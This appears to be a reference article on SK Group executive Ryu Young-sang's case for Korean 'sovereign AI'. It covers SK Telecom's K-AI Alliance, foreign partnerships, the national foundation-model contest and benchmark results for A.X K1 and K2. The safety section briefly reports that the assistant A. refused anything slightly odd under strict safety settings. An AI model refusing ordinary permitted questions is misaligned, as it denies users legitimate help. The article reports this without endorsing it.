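# Ryu Young-sang on Korean AI sovereignty and SK Telecom's sovereign AI models

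## Who Ryu Young-sang is and what "sovereign AI" means in Korea

Ryu Young-sang (유영상) is a South Korean executive who ran SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, from November 2021 to the end of October 2025. He now chairs the AI committee of the SUPEX Council, the top decision-making body of SK Group, a conglomerate that includes SK Telecom, the memory-chip maker SK hynix and a large energy business. Since early 2023 he has argued in public that Korea needs its own AI models, its own alliance of AI companies and its own computing capacity, and that it should work with foreign companies to get them. Such a programme is usually called "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build, run or control without needing the consent of foreign suppliers. The term is loose, and people who favour sovereign AI disagree about which parts have to be Korean.

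### From mobile networks to the AI committee

Ryu joined SK Telecom in 2000, and the company credits him with an integral part in the purchase of SK hynix in 2012. He ran its mobile network business from 2019 and became chief executive on 1 November 2021, when SK Telecom was splitting off its sister company SK Square (S&P Global, 2021). He took over a plan to turn the phone company into an "AI and digital infrastructure company" and to raise annual revenue from about 15 trillion won to 22 trillion won by 2025, according to Asia Economy's *SK Telecom Appoints Yoo Sang-young as New CEO*.

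A year into the job, Ryu met reporters at a company technology event. Oh, in *Yoo Young-sang, SKT CEO, "Telecom Social Responsibility, Leading AI Development*, quotes him on a "very heavy responsibility" to lead AI development and build the ecosystem around it. Ryu's plan had three parts: rework the existing business with AI, launch new services such as the assistant A. (pronounced "A-dot"), and sell AI to other industries. He wanted the company to be worth 40 trillion won by 2026. In Oh's account, Ryu justified the plan by corporate value and public duty and did not yet mention national independence.

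On 25 September 2025 Ryu told a staff meeting that SK Telecom would gather its AI work into an in-house company and that he would head it. The plan was to invest about 5 trillion won (US$3.5 billion) over five years and to exceed that amount in annual sales by 2030, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Telecom forms AI CIC in-house company to pursue internal AI innovation* (2025). Hackers had breached SK Telecom earlier that year, and on 30 October SK Group announced Ryu's replacement as chief executive. He stepped down to take responsibility for the breach, according to Financial News' *Deployment of Field-Oriented Leaders" Lee Hyung-hee Promoted to Vice Chairman at SK* (2025). TelecomTV's *SKT suffers cyberbreach fallout, appoints new CEO* describes him as moving "upstairs" to the group council, and both descriptions seem fair.

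His successor, Jung Jai-hun, is a former judge who joined in 2020 as head of the legal group (Asia Economy, *SK Telecom Appoints Former Judge Jaeheon Jung as New CEO*). Jung continued in the direction Ryu had set. Although he took over after a breach, his first official engagement, on 3 November 2025, was SK Telecom's keynote at SK Group's AI summit, where he spoke about AI data centres (Asia Economy, 2025).

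SK Group has since made two rounds of senior appointments, and Ryu appears to have kept his post through both. In the round of 30 October 2026, the group left most of its main chief executives in place. *SK그룹, '안정 속 쇄신' 인사…에너지 수장 교체·하이닉스 미주총괄 신설* (박, 2026) lists changes at the SUPEX Council but none at its AI committee, and four weeks later Ryu gave a speech as the committee's chair. *최태원의 'AI 플라이휠' 속도…반도체 넘어 에너지에도 힘 싣는 SK* (류, 2026) reports that the round of 3 December added a research-support team to the Council, but mentions no change to the committee. That round did undo some of Ryu's own work, as SK Telecom scrapped its year-old division into a mobile company and an AI company and put one executive over both to tie the two businesses closer together.

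### The talks

Ryu has made his case mainly on these occasions:

- February 2023, Barcelona, around the Mobile World Congress, the telecom industry's main trade fair. He announced the K-AI Alliance, a group of Korean AI companies.
- November 2024, Seoul, a keynote at the SK AI Summit. This is the group's own showcase. That year's edition drew more than 30,000 people on site and online, by the count in SK Telecom's *국내 최대 AI 콘퍼런스 ‘SK AI Summit 2025’ 개최* (2025).
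- March 2025, Barcelona again. He announced a plan for a data centre with 60,000 AI processors and a foreign partner, as IEEE ComSoc's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea’s largest AI data center* (2025) recounts.
- August 2025, remarks to reporters, in the year the science ministry began its competition among Korean teams building large models.
- 2 July 2026, Seoul, a special address at the AI forum of the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea. He argued that Korea should export the output of AI as well as chips.
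- 27 November 2026, Seoul, a keynote at the K-AI Alliance's yearly meeting, before some 50 people from member companies and staff from SK's main affiliates.

Ryu gave no summit keynote in 2026 because SK skipped the event that year. SK moved it to the first half of the year, starting in 2027, to link it with Nvidia's spring conference, as 박 (2026), in *[단독] SK AI 서밋, 상반기 개최한다…엔비디아 'GTC'와 연계 추진*, reported.

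How much weight a remark on this list can bear depends partly on Ryu's role and audience at the time. He gave the first four talks as chief executive of the company that would have to deliver what he described, and the last two as chair of a group committee. He asked the American Chamber for a Korean foundation model and also for big foreign technology companies to put their AI data centres in Korea. With the Korean start-ups in November, he focused on the threat from those companies. They are building up strength on their own from infrastructure to applications, he said, so Korean firms must pool theirs, according to 박 (2026), in *SK, K-AI 얼라이언스 제대로…"100개사·기업가치 100조 목표*. The two positions are compatible, but either speech alone would give a lopsided idea of his view.

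The public record of these talks consists mostly of press reports and company releases, which include only the parts of Ryu's arguments that a reporter or press office selected. Many of the English versions are machine translations, and the names in them vary and are sometimes wrong. SK Telecom writes "Ryu", most Korean papers' English pages write "Yoo", and Oh's article uses both "Yoo" and "Yu". Asia Economy reported his appointment under the name "Yoo Sang-young". Its report on Jung's keynote, which is labeled as AI-translated, calls SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, "Paik Tae-won". SK Telecom spells Jung's name "Jung Jai-hun", while Financial News' *Jeong Jae-heon, SKT CEO* (2025) spells it "Jeong Jae-heon".

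Software that gets names wrong can get terms wrong too, so the Korean reports are the better guide to wording, but they are not always independent of one another. SK announced the November keynote on 29 November, two days after the event, and the press reported it that day. *유영상 SK AI 위원장, AI 시대 필수 서비스 제시…생태계 확장 논의* (김, 2026) came out the same day and probably draws on the same SK material as 박's report.

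### The technical words

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses, such as answering customers or summarising contracts. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training a model from scratch means starting with random parameters. This is slow and expensive, so many companies instead train a finished model a little further.

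They can do this because some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A Korean company can download a foreign model, train it on more Korean text and run it on machines in Korea, and the original developer has no practical way to switch off that copy. But the company still depends on the developer to make the next version and publish it.

A token is a small unit of text, image or sound that a model reads and produces. A word may be one token or several. Suppliers usually price AI use by the token, so Ryu can talk about tokens as a commodity that a country makes, buys and sells.

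Producing tokens takes processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits next to the processor. The chip has to fetch a large share of the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, so memory speed limits how fast it can produce them. Korean firms, including SK hynix, make most of the world's HBM. Korea is therefore indispensable to the AI industry's memory supply, but it buys much of the other technology it needs for AI from abroad. Much of Ryu's argument starts from that imbalance.

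### Three meanings of "sovereign AI"

In its most modest sense, sovereign AI means a model that works well in Korean, including the language's levels of politeness, and reflects the history, law and customs that Korean users take for granted. Koreans need such a model, but a foreign company can supply it. A Korean hospital or ministry could buy access to an American model that met this standard, so this kind of sovereignty is compatible with complete dependence on the seller.

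A stricter sense requires a model that a Korean organisation owns and has trained in Korea. The science ministry's national competition is based on this idea. Its Korean title uses the word *dokja* (독자), which means "independent" or "one's own". SK Telecom (2025) calls it the "Sovereign AI Foundation Model" project in the English release that introduced A.X K1, the company's 519-billion-parameter entry. "Sovereign" implies more than *dokja*, because a team can build a model entirely its own and still train it on imported processors. The team still gains a model that no foreign developer can withdraw, and engineers who know how to make the next one. Ryu also asks for a foundation model of "our own" in the Korean report of his July speech.

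In its broadest sense, sovereign AI covers the whole chain, from the power station to the service on a user's phone. Almost no country could meet that definition literally, and in practice Korean companies use the phrase for projects with a foreign supplier at their centre. In November 2026 SK Telecom signed an agreement with Nvidia and Rebellions, a Korean AI chip designer, to develop a system that combines Nvidia's GPUs with NPUs, processors designed for neural networks. The stated purpose was "Korean-style sovereign AI infrastructure", according to 곽 (2026), in *[포토] 발표하는 정석근 SK텔레콤 최고기술책임자(CTO) 겸 AI CIC*.

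The nearest thing to an official definition of sovereign AI comes from Ha Jung-woo, the full-time vice-chair of the presidential-level body that sets national AI strategy. At a forum in the National Assembly's office building on 2 September 2026, he said sovereign AI covers everything "from power to use", not just training a model on a lot of Korean so that it understands Korean culture. Because Korea cannot do everything itself, he said, it should build up the capabilities it can strategically develop and make sure it can fill the gaps with global partners while taking the lead itself. He called this "the definition of sovereign AI", according to 최 (2026), in *[현장] 하정우, "AI 데이터센터는 토큰 공장"⋯소버린 AI '전력'까지 넓혔다*.

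Ha's version has the advantage of being achievable. It requires more than the modest sense, but it doesn't take the broadest sense literally, since foreign partners may supply parts of the chain. It therefore depends on the meaning of "lead", which he left largely open. His one hint was that building many data centres in Korea and renting them to big foreign companies would keep little of the value in the country. Beyond that, a generous reader could count almost any joint project with a Korean participant. A more useful test is whether the joint system could survive the partner's departure. If Nvidia stopped selling to SK Telecom, could the system carry on with Rebellions' chips, at what loss of performance, and after how long? "Lead" would mean something if the system could continue, even more slowly, but if it stopped entirely, the Korean side would have been a favoured customer.

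That test can have a different answer at each level of the chain, which Ha, Ryu and Chey divide in much the same way, into energy, chips, data centres, models and services. In July, Ryu described what he calls an AI factory, which includes GPUs, HBM, servers, power, cooling and models. In November, Chey urged the heads of SK companies to expand beyond chips, infrastructure and energy into models and services (Ko, 2026, *SK chairman calls for AI expansion beyond chips into models, services*). Ryu and Chey's agreement is weak evidence that this is the right list for Korea, because it is also a list of what SK sells. SK hynix makes memory, SK Innovation supplies energy, and SK Telecom runs data centres, trains models and offers the A. assistant.

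Korean and foreign parts mix at nearly every level. The memory is Korean, but the processors beside it are mostly Nvidia's. SK Telecom is building its large data centre in the southeastern city of Ulsan with the American company Amazon Web Services. The Korean model A.X K1 competes for users with foreign models that are easy to access. Services may be the weakest level, and Ryu has come close to conceding this. He told the alliance in November that the cycle in which AI earnings pay for further AI investment has not yet spread from infrastructure, where capital drives it, to applications. He called the next one to two years an important turning point.

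## Building at home while working with foreign companies

Ryu's formula for getting Korea its own AI is "self-reliance and collaboration". SK Telecom builds some of the technology itself and obtains the rest through partners and investments. The company made this official policy in September 2023, and on 12 August 2025 Ryu told reporters that it had not changed, according to Asia Economy's *SK Telecom CEO Yoo Youngsang*. Pieced together from several talks, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

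1. Korea has many AI experts compared with other countries, but it is still far behind the United States and China.
2. No Korean company can close that gap alone.
3. Korean companies should therefore pool their people and technology.
4. Even together they can't make everything, so they should build what they can and buy the rest or find partners for it.

Ryu repeats the second step most often. KED Global's *SK Telecom accelerates AI push via alliance with more partners* (2024) quotes him as saying in July 2024, "You alone cannot keep up with the pace of AI innovation." *SK, K-AI 얼라이언스 판 키운다…투자자·빅테크 연결* (류, 2026) reports that he made the same point in California in June 2026. The fourth step is the weak one because Ryu gives no rule for deciding which technology Korea has to own. Without such a rule, almost any mix of Korean and foreign parts fits the formula.

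### The Barcelona press conference

Ryu announced the K-AI Alliance in Barcelona on 26 February 2023. The first seven members, as listed in KED Global's *S.Korea's SK Telecom to advance AI tech through partnerships* (2023), were:

- Phantom AI, which writes self-driving software
- Sapeon, an AI chip designer spun off from SK Telecom
- Bespin Global, which manages cloud services for other companies
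- Moloco, a machine-learning company that works in advertising
- Konan Technology, which develops language models
- Swit, which makes a collaboration tool for offices
- Tuat, an AI start-up

The alliance began largely as an investment portfolio, because SK Telecom had founded, funded or just decided to invest in at least five of the members.

In Oh's (2023) transcript, *Yoo Young-sang, SKT CEO*, Ryu called the alliance "my ambition" and said he wanted more than half of Korea's AI experts in it. KED Global reported the goal as more than half of the top Korean AI companies, which is a much easier target. Ryu said at the same event that fewer than ten Korean companies were reasonably good at AI (Oh, 2023). Half of them would be five at most, and he already had seven members, though not necessarily from that group. Getting half of the experts would have meant winning over people who worked for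 rivals or in universities. He didn't estimate how many experts there were.

Ryu took a phone company into AI for commercial reasons. Carriers have many customers but little contact with them, because people spend their time in other companies' apps. Ryu thought AI could give carriers another chance to compete for that time, and pointed out that Microsoft, with 3% of the search market, could suddenly challenge Google, with more than 80%. SK Telecom could move early because it had few existing services to lose.

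Ryu was much less confident about the models themselves. When a reporter asked what set SK Telecom apart from global technology companies, he answered that carriers should make language models suited to their own industry. If SK Telecom tried to make fully general models, he said, "I doubt we can beat Google or MS."

The only remark about national AI in Oh's transcript came from Lee Han-joo, the chief executive of Bespin Global, who said that each nation needs its own AI engine and that the open question was whether the carriers or someone else would take charge of it. Ryu later made a similar argument, so the remark is easy to misattribute to him. In the same answer, Lee announced a customer-service product that combined his company's chatbot platform with ChatGPT and would run on Microsoft's cloud.

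### From doubt to a national model

Less than three years later, SK Telecom entered A.X K1, a general-purpose model, in the science ministry's competition. Ryu said in August 2025 that the company had been developing its own models since the days of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and that this experience helped it get selected.

Government support, which Ryu called a catalyst, explains only part of the change, because his tone had changed before the competition began. In a message to staff in spring 2025, he described A.X 4.0, then nearly finished, as a Korean-specialised model that "rivals the capabilities of leading global LLMs [large language models]" (Ryu, in *For the Renaissance of SK Telecom*). By then SK Telecom had two more years of practice, and it was claiming strength in Korean, a narrower claim than beating Google.

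The purpose also changed. In 2023 Ryu was answering a question about competing for customers, where a second-best model may be worth little. A national model can be worth having even if it is second-best, as long as Korea controls it and it is good enough to use. SK Telecom also describes A.X K1 as a "teacher model" for smaller and specialised applications, which is fairly close to the industry models Ryu preferred in 2023. So he could consistently believe both that Korea should build a general model and that it won't beat Google's.

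### What became of the alliance

The alliance has grown steadily. It had 11 members by June 2023, according to Asia Economy's *SKT Hosts 'K-AI Alliance Unite' in Silicon Valley, USA* (2023). It had 18 in July 2024 and, according to Asia Economy's *SKT and Member Companies Hold 'IR Pitching Day'* (2025), 25 in January 2025. In 2026 SK moved the alliance from SK Telecom to Ryu's AI committee, so it moved with him when he changed jobs. The alliance had 50 members in June that year and 54 in November.

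SK now wants 100 members with a combined value of 100 trillion won, an average of 1 trillion won each, 박 reported. That total would measure how well the investments have done, whereas the goal Ryu set in Barcelona, a share of the country's experts, would measure how far Korea had pooled its talent. By 류's account, more than 35% of the members are headquartered abroad, in countries including the United States, Singapore and Japan. Korea has less control over these companies, though those with Korean founders may well have good reasons to be based in California.

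The joint work is harder to assess than the membership. In Barcelona, SK Telecom promised a self-driving package that would combine Phantom AI's software with Sapeon's X340 chip, due in 2024. Sapeon merged with Rebellions at the end of that year, and the combined company took the Rebellions name. SK announces the total number of members and introduces new ones, so a member that left quietly would be hard to spot.

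Two later collaborations matter more for sovereignty. Datumo, a member that tests the reliability of AI systems, joined SK Telecom's core team for the national project, according to SK Telecom's *Building a More Reliable AI Ecosystem*. Rebellions is to supply the Korean chips for SK Telecom's joint system with Nvidia. Each member does a specific job that SK Telecom would otherwise have had to do itself or buy elsewhere. Much of the alliance's other activity consists of trade-fair stands, investor pitches and introductions to customers, which are useful to start-ups but don't pool talent in the way Ryu argues for.

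### The AI Pyramid and the telecom alliance

Ryu turned the formula into a company plan on 26 September 2023 and called it the AI Pyramid. Its bottom layer is infrastructure, meaning data centres, chips and language models. The other two layers are "AIX", which means applying AI in other industries, and services, of which A. is one. SK Telecom said it would raise AI's share of its investment from 12% in 2019–2023 to 33% in 2024–2028. It aimed for revenue of more than 25 trillion won by 2028, according to Asia Economy's *SK Telecom "Tripling AI Investment Share... Targeting 25 Trillion KRW Revenue"*.

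By July 2024 Ryu was telling staff that it was time to work out how to make money from AI (Asia Economy's *SKT Yoo Young-sang*). AI Pyramid 2.0, which he explained in the spring 2025 message, followed from that. It has a demand side, where SK Telecom uses AI in its network and marketing to cut costs, and a supply side, where it sells data-centre capacity, business software and A., which then had 9 million subscribers. Ryu thought a company learns to sell AI by first using it.

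Foreign companies were prominent among SK Telecom's suppliers. It rented out GPUs through a partnership with the American company Lambda, and Ryu also named Anthropic, Penguin Solutions and Perplexity as successful partnerships. He defined collaboration as a way of "strategically supplementing" the company's own capabilities, though the partners' contributions were probably supplementary in some products and central in others.

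The Global Telco AI Alliance was Ryu's attempt at collaboration among equals. SK Telecom, Deutsche Telekom, Singtel of Singapore and e& of the United Arab Emirates formed it in July 2023, and SoftBank of Japan joined in early 2024. Ryu had explained in Barcelona that he wanted such collaboration because Korean services such as the app shop One Store and the streaming service Wavve could do well at home and still struggle to survive without global scale. Together, the five carriers had 1.3 billion customers.

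The alliance's founders signed a contract in June 2024 for a joint venture, with equal investments, to build a multilingual language model for telecom companies (Deutsche Telekom, 2024). Ryu expected members to be using the model within the year, according to The Korea Times' *SKT CEO vows to deliver game-changing AI services with global alliance*. No single carrier would have controlled the venture, so it is an odd fit for national sovereignty. It would also have involved American suppliers, since SK Telecom and Deutsche Telekom had already planned to develop such a model with Anthropic and Meta, according to an earlier Deutsche Telekom release.

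SK Telecom has continued to work with other Asian carriers since Ryu left. In June 2026, SK Telecom, NTT of Japan and Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan announced a $500 million fund to invest in AI technology (박, 2026, *SKT, 日 NTT와 5억달러 'AI 펀드' 조성…한일 경제연대 가속*).

### The Anthropic stake

In 2023, SK Telecom invested $100 million in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In August 2025, Ryu said that Anthropic's value had grown "more than fiftyfold in just two years".

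The fiftyfold figure was too high at the time. Press reports put Anthropic's valuation at about $4.1 billion in its May 2023 funding round, so fiftyfold growth would have required a valuation of about $205 billion. Its last completed round before Ryu spoke, in March 2025, valued it at $61.5 billion, or 15 times the 2023 figure. The next round, announced three weeks after his remark, valued it at $183 billion, or about 45 times the 2023 figure. Anthropic passed the fiftyfold mark in February 2026, when it was valued at $380 billion. SK Telecom's shares in Anthropic will have gained less than these multiples, since part of each new valuation is money that new investors put in.

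Ryu said that SK Telecom chose such investments more for the alliance than for the financial return, but on the evidence so far, the return is the clearer success. SK Telecom's stake in Anthropic, a few per cent at most, gives it a friendly supplier and a large profit, but doesn't let SK Telecom or Korea decide what Anthropic builds or whom it serves.

### The in-house AI company

SK Telecom's 5-trillion-won in-house company, launched in September 2025, was supposed to combine building at home and working with foreign companies in one organisation. It took in services, data centres and the company's own foundation models, and Ryu said it would help the national AI strategy succeed. He ran it for about five weeks. On 31 October, SK Telecom named Yoo Kyung-sang and Jung Seok-geun as joint heads, according to Asia Economy's *SKT Appoints Yoo Kyungsang and Jung Seokgeun, Former Google and Naver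 Executives*.

The reorganisation of December 2026 again separated SK Telecom's domestic AI development from its collaboration with foreign companies. Han Myung-jin, who had run the mobile business, now heads a combined telecom and AI organisation, which includes a unit for the national foundation-model project and other government AI work. Jung Seok-geun runs the data-centre business, where the company wants closer cooperation with global technology companies (안, 2026, *SKT, 양대 CIC 체제 개편⋯'사업총괄' 신설해 통신·AI 역량 결집*). The two managers may end up competing for the same money and chips.

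### A Korean service on a foreign model

Under its "multi-LLM" strategy, SK Telecom has prepared to offer companies and ministries a combination of its own model, Anthropic's and Konan's, according to Asia Economy's *SKT Advances Multi-LLM... Targeting Generative AI Market for Enterprise and Public Use*. A Korean ministry could buy a chatbot from SK Telecom that speaks good Korean and has support staff in Seoul, but gets its answers from Anthropic's Claude.

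A chatbot that runs only on Claude is not sovereign in any useful sense, because it would stop working if Anthropic withdrew access. Further training does little to change this. SK Telecom built its telecom model by training A.X, GPT and Claude further on telecom data (Asia Economy's *SKT to Launch Carrier-Exclusive LLM in June... Enhancing Customer Service Efficiency*). If OpenAI or Anthropic withdrew, SK Telecom would keep the data but would have to repeat the training on another model. Including A.X does help, because SK Telecom could move the ministry to it, perhaps with some loss of quality.

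SK Telecom's project with Nvidia and Rebellions may be a better example of building at home while working with foreign companies. Jung Seok-geun said that Korean models still rely heavily on servers abroad. SK Telecom would therefore run A.X K2 and other Korean models in its own data centre and let customers use them over the network without buying hardware, a product Jung calls "sovereign tokens". Nvidia would supply the connecting technology and the system design. Park Sung-hyun, the chief executive of Rebellions, said that sovereign AI doesn't require every part to be Korean, and that matching Nvidia's connecting technology alone would take three to four years and enormous capital (안, 박 and 권, 2026, *SKT, 엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 결합⋯"소버린 AI 토큰 공급"(종합)*).

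Park has a commercial interest in this argument because his company sells the Korean part. I still think he is right about the main point, because a foreign developer can cut off a hosted model the same day it decides to. If Nvidia stopped selling to Korea, the chips it had already delivered should keep working for years, and Korea would feel the loss when it needed to expand or replace them.

One objection to these partnerships is that they can make Korea dependent on foreign companies. Ha Jung-woo, then head of AI research at Naver, an internet company that competes with SK Telecom in AI, raised it in 2023. He said that once Korea depends technologically on companies like Microsoft and Google, even the state will find it hard to manage them (Asia Economy (2023)). Each contract that runs on a foreign model earns money now, but it also gives the foreign developer a customer that the Korean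 model could have had. SK Telecom's history gives the objection some support. The company tried to develop AI in-house before shifting towards partnerships, and an industry official told KED Global that SK had "seen the limitations" of working alone.

Ryu seems not to have answered Ha directly, but he would probably say that Korea is too far behind to wait until it can make everything itself, and that a company that keeps building its own models can use foreign ones without getting locked into them. The record partly supports this, since SK Telecom produced A.X 4.0, A.X K1 and A.X K2 after it had invested in Anthropic. Partnership could still leave those models with few users. The best measure of this would be the share of SK Telecom's AI traffic that runs on A.X when customers are free to choose.

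### Safety

Ryu has said little about AI safety, and most of it is about how strict safety measures should be. In Barcelona he said that SK Telecom had applied very strict safety measures to A., which made it "less fun" because it refused to answer anything slightly odd. He said that too much safety could be a problem and that deciding where to set the boundary was "somewhat an art".

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, an international meeting on AI governance, Ryu called for wider access to AI infrastructure, attention to jobs, and measures against bias in training data (Asia Economy's *SKT President Yoo Young-sang*). He also said that a science ministry contest to find weaknesses in Korean companies' models had made SK Telecom reflect deeply on safety. In Copenhagen the following month, he asked companies to cooperate on governance for safe AI (Asia Economy's *Yoo Young-sang, SKT CEO,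 Promotes AI Sales on International Stage*).

He doesn't base the case for sovereignty on safety in any of these remarks. He comes closest in the Seoul talk, where he offered Korean work on chips and data centres as a response to AI's energy use and unequal access. He didn't argue that a country can inspect and correct a model more thoroughly if it owns it. According to 권 (2026), in *유영상 SK AI 위원장 "반도체 넘어 토큰 수출국 돼야"...AI 3대 강국 승부수*, his July 2026 address to the American Chamber was about trade and industrial strength.

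## The case for a Korean foundation model

When Ryu asked the American Chamber for a Korean foundation model in July 2026, he relied on four premises, only some of which he has argued for himself.

- Foreign models serve Korean users and institutions less well. This premise comes mainly from SK Telecom's engineers. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) sets the goal of a model that deeply understands Korean language and culture.
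- Relying on foreign models is a risk. The same report wants to reduce that reliance.
- Korean companies can build a competitive model. Ryu does say this, and he credits SK Telecom's long experience.
- The benefit justifies public money. Ryu has called government support a catalyst, but the fuller argument is from Yang Seung-hyun, SK Telecom's chief technology officer in 2025. Yang, in *[Executive Column] Proprietary AI Foundation Model*, describes the work as a foundation for Korean industry for the next 10 to 20 years.

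### The earlier A.X models

Ryu said in August 2025 that SK Telecom, while building its own models, had also used open source to absorb the latest technology "at minimal cost and effort", Asia Economy reported. The company had released models of both kinds a month earlier. It trained A.X 3.1 from scratch, in versions of 34 billion and 7 billion parameters. According to the A.X 4.0 model card, the company made that model by further training Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Korean text.

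The model that Ryu told staff would rival the world's leading ones was built on a Chinese one. This was an inexpensive way to get a model that was good at Korean, but it doesn't show that SK Telecom could have built a model of that quality on its own. Evidence for that has to come from A.X 3.1, which was much smaller, and from the two models SK Telecom has since trained for the government.

### The national project and "from scratch"

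On 4 August 2025 the science ministry chose SK Telecom's consortium as one of five teams for its national foundation-model project. LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, Upstage and NC AI led the others. SK Telecom's partners included the game company Krafton, the chip designer Rebellions and two universities. The ministry supports the teams, mostly with processors, and evaluates them about every six months until two remain. The first evaluation was due that December. Yang promised a new model, trained from scratch, with at least 95% of the performance of the global frontier models.

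Training a model "from scratch" means only that its parameters start as random numbers. A team can still borrow the design and training text, and use other models to help train it. SK Telecom did all three, as its reports disclose. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed the attention mechanism that A.X K1 and A.X K2 use to relate each token to earlier ones. Much of K2's English web text comes from a collection that Nvidia published. SK Telecom also used A.X 4.0 and its light version to produce some of K1's training text, so Qwen probably had a small influence on K1 through them. In K2's final training, a "strong external model" wrote reference answers for judging some of K2's responses, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

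The teams argued over the definition in January 2026. The head of Sionic AI, a start-up, alleged that Upstage had derived its model from one by Zhipu, a Chinese developer. Upstage showed its training records in public, and he apologised. Naver Cloud was in a weaker position because its model processed images with a component whose trained parameters came from Qwen. On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for failing the independence requirement and NC AI for its low overall score.

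The ministry's distinction between reusing published designs and reusing trained parameters is defensible. Researchers everywhere reuse published designs, and banning this would have left Korean teams worse off with no gain in control. A team that uses another company's trained parameters, however, hasn't shown that it can make that part itself. But a strict rule also rewards a team for spending scarce computing time on a component it could have downloaded for free.

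### First place in the second round

정 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존* that the ministry filled a vacant place with Motif Technologies, a start-up that joined through an extra call for teams. On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

The ministry did not publish the rankings at first. After complaints about transparency, it named the winner of each part on 20 August and released the totals a week later. SK Telecom came first with 70.6 points out of 100 (선, 2026, *과기부, 독파모 2차 평가 점수 공개···SKT 70.6점 1위*). The category averages that the ministry had already given add up to an average of about 68.9 for the four teams, so the win was narrow.

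Benchmarks counted for 40 points, ten outside experts for 35 and users for 25. SK Telecom led on a Korean government agency's benchmark, with 13.4 points out of 15, and among 49 heads of AI start-ups who tried the models. LG led with the experts and the general public. Motif led on the index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models worldwide, with 11.9 points out of 25. The four-team average was 9.48, which implies that the other three teams, all of which survived, averaged only about 8.7. The reported scores are from 서 (2026), *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

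The ministry eliminated the team with the best score on the international benchmark. Its second vice-minister said that Motif's technology was world-class but that its model had done less well on usability. He also said that an allegation of tuning models to the published tests did not affect the result, and that Artificial Analysis had found no evidence of systematic memorisation (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*). Rewarding usability is reasonable if ministries and factories are to use the winner, but first place under these rules is weak evidence that K2 is close to the world's best.

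In July, the plan was to choose the final two teams at the end of 2026. By August, the date had moved to early 2027, according to *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026). SK Telecom was still one of three teams in early December.

### How good the models are

Both models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts. A router picks a few of them to process each token. Most of K2's layers have 256 experts and use eight at a time, plus one that is always on. The whole model still has to fit in memory, but the amount of computation depends mostly on the active part.

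| | A.X K1 | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 519 billion | 688 billion |
| Active per token | 33 billion | 33 billion |
| Active share | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| Training tokens | about 10 trillion | about 8.5 trillion |
| Nvidia processors | 1,024, later 1,536 H200 | 512 B200 |
| Main training run | about 73 days | about 70 days |

SK Telecom compared K1 with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6. K1 scored highest on AIME25, an American mathematics contest, with 89.8 against 88.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 86.0 for GLM-4.6. It scored far lower than both on questions about long documents, with 36.0 against 53.3 and 54.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it scored 8.6 against 13.0 and 13.3.

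The report's results hardly support its summary's claim that K1 has a "distinctive advantage" in Korean. Of the five tests of Korean knowledge and language, K1 beat both rivals only on KMMLU and tied with GLM-4.6 on another. On KoBALT, a test of Korean linguistics, it scored 48.8, while both rivals scored above 59. K1 also did not reach Yang's 95% target on every test, even against open models that were not at the frontier.

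K2 is much better. SK Telecom compared it with six open-weight models: Qwen3.5, Nemotron 3 Ultra, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | A.X K1 | A.X K2 | Best of the six rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME26 (mathematics) | 91.3 | 97.1 | DeepSeek-V4 Flash, 96.7 |
| Apex (12 very hard contest problems) | 1.0 | 45.8 | DeepSeek-V4 Flash, 28.1 |
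| KMMLU-Pro (Korean professional exams) | 68.9 | 80.5 | DeepSeek-V4 Flash, 78.8 |
| CLIcK (Korean culture and language) | 85.3 | 91.6 | DeepSeek-V4 Flash, 89.6 |
| KoBALT (Korean linguistics) | 51.0 | 73.0 | DeepSeek-V4 Flash, 75.3 |
| τ²-Bench (telecom customer service) | 86.0 | 98.0 | GLM-5.1, 97.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3 | 27.8 | Kimi-K2.6, 35.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 24.1 | 41.0 | Kimi-K2.6, 53.5 |
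| Terminal Bench (command-line tasks) | not given | 36.0 | Kimi-K2.6, 65.9 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | not given | 9.3 | GLM-5.1, 29.1 |

K2 came first on six of the 19 benchmarks in the full comparison, by two points or less on all but Apex. It came last on Terminal Bench and BrowseComp, a weakness in a model that SK Telecom presents as a foundation for agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The company says it did only limited training for agent tasks.

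Some of K2's advertised gains are measured only against K1, so they don't show whether K2 is faster or cheaper to run than Qwen or DeepSeek. Kim Tae-yoon, the head of SK Telecom's foundation-model team, said in an interview that K2 improved on K1 by an average of 32.2 percentage points across 14 benchmarks (안, 2026, *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨*). Without extra optimisation, K2 processes inputs of 120,000 tokens 35% faster than K1, but inputs of 32,000 tokens 18% more slowly.

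SK Telecom's report leaves closed models out of its main comparison, so it doesn't compare K2 with the leading public models of December 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The scores against Kimi-K2.6 give a rough idea of the gap. Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model already available in July, beat K2 on every coding, science and general test in the comparison, and K2 did better only in mathematics, Korean and telecom customer service. K2 is a good open-weight model by mid-2026 standards and strong in mathematics, but it is well behind the frontier.

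### Too little money, or the wrong race

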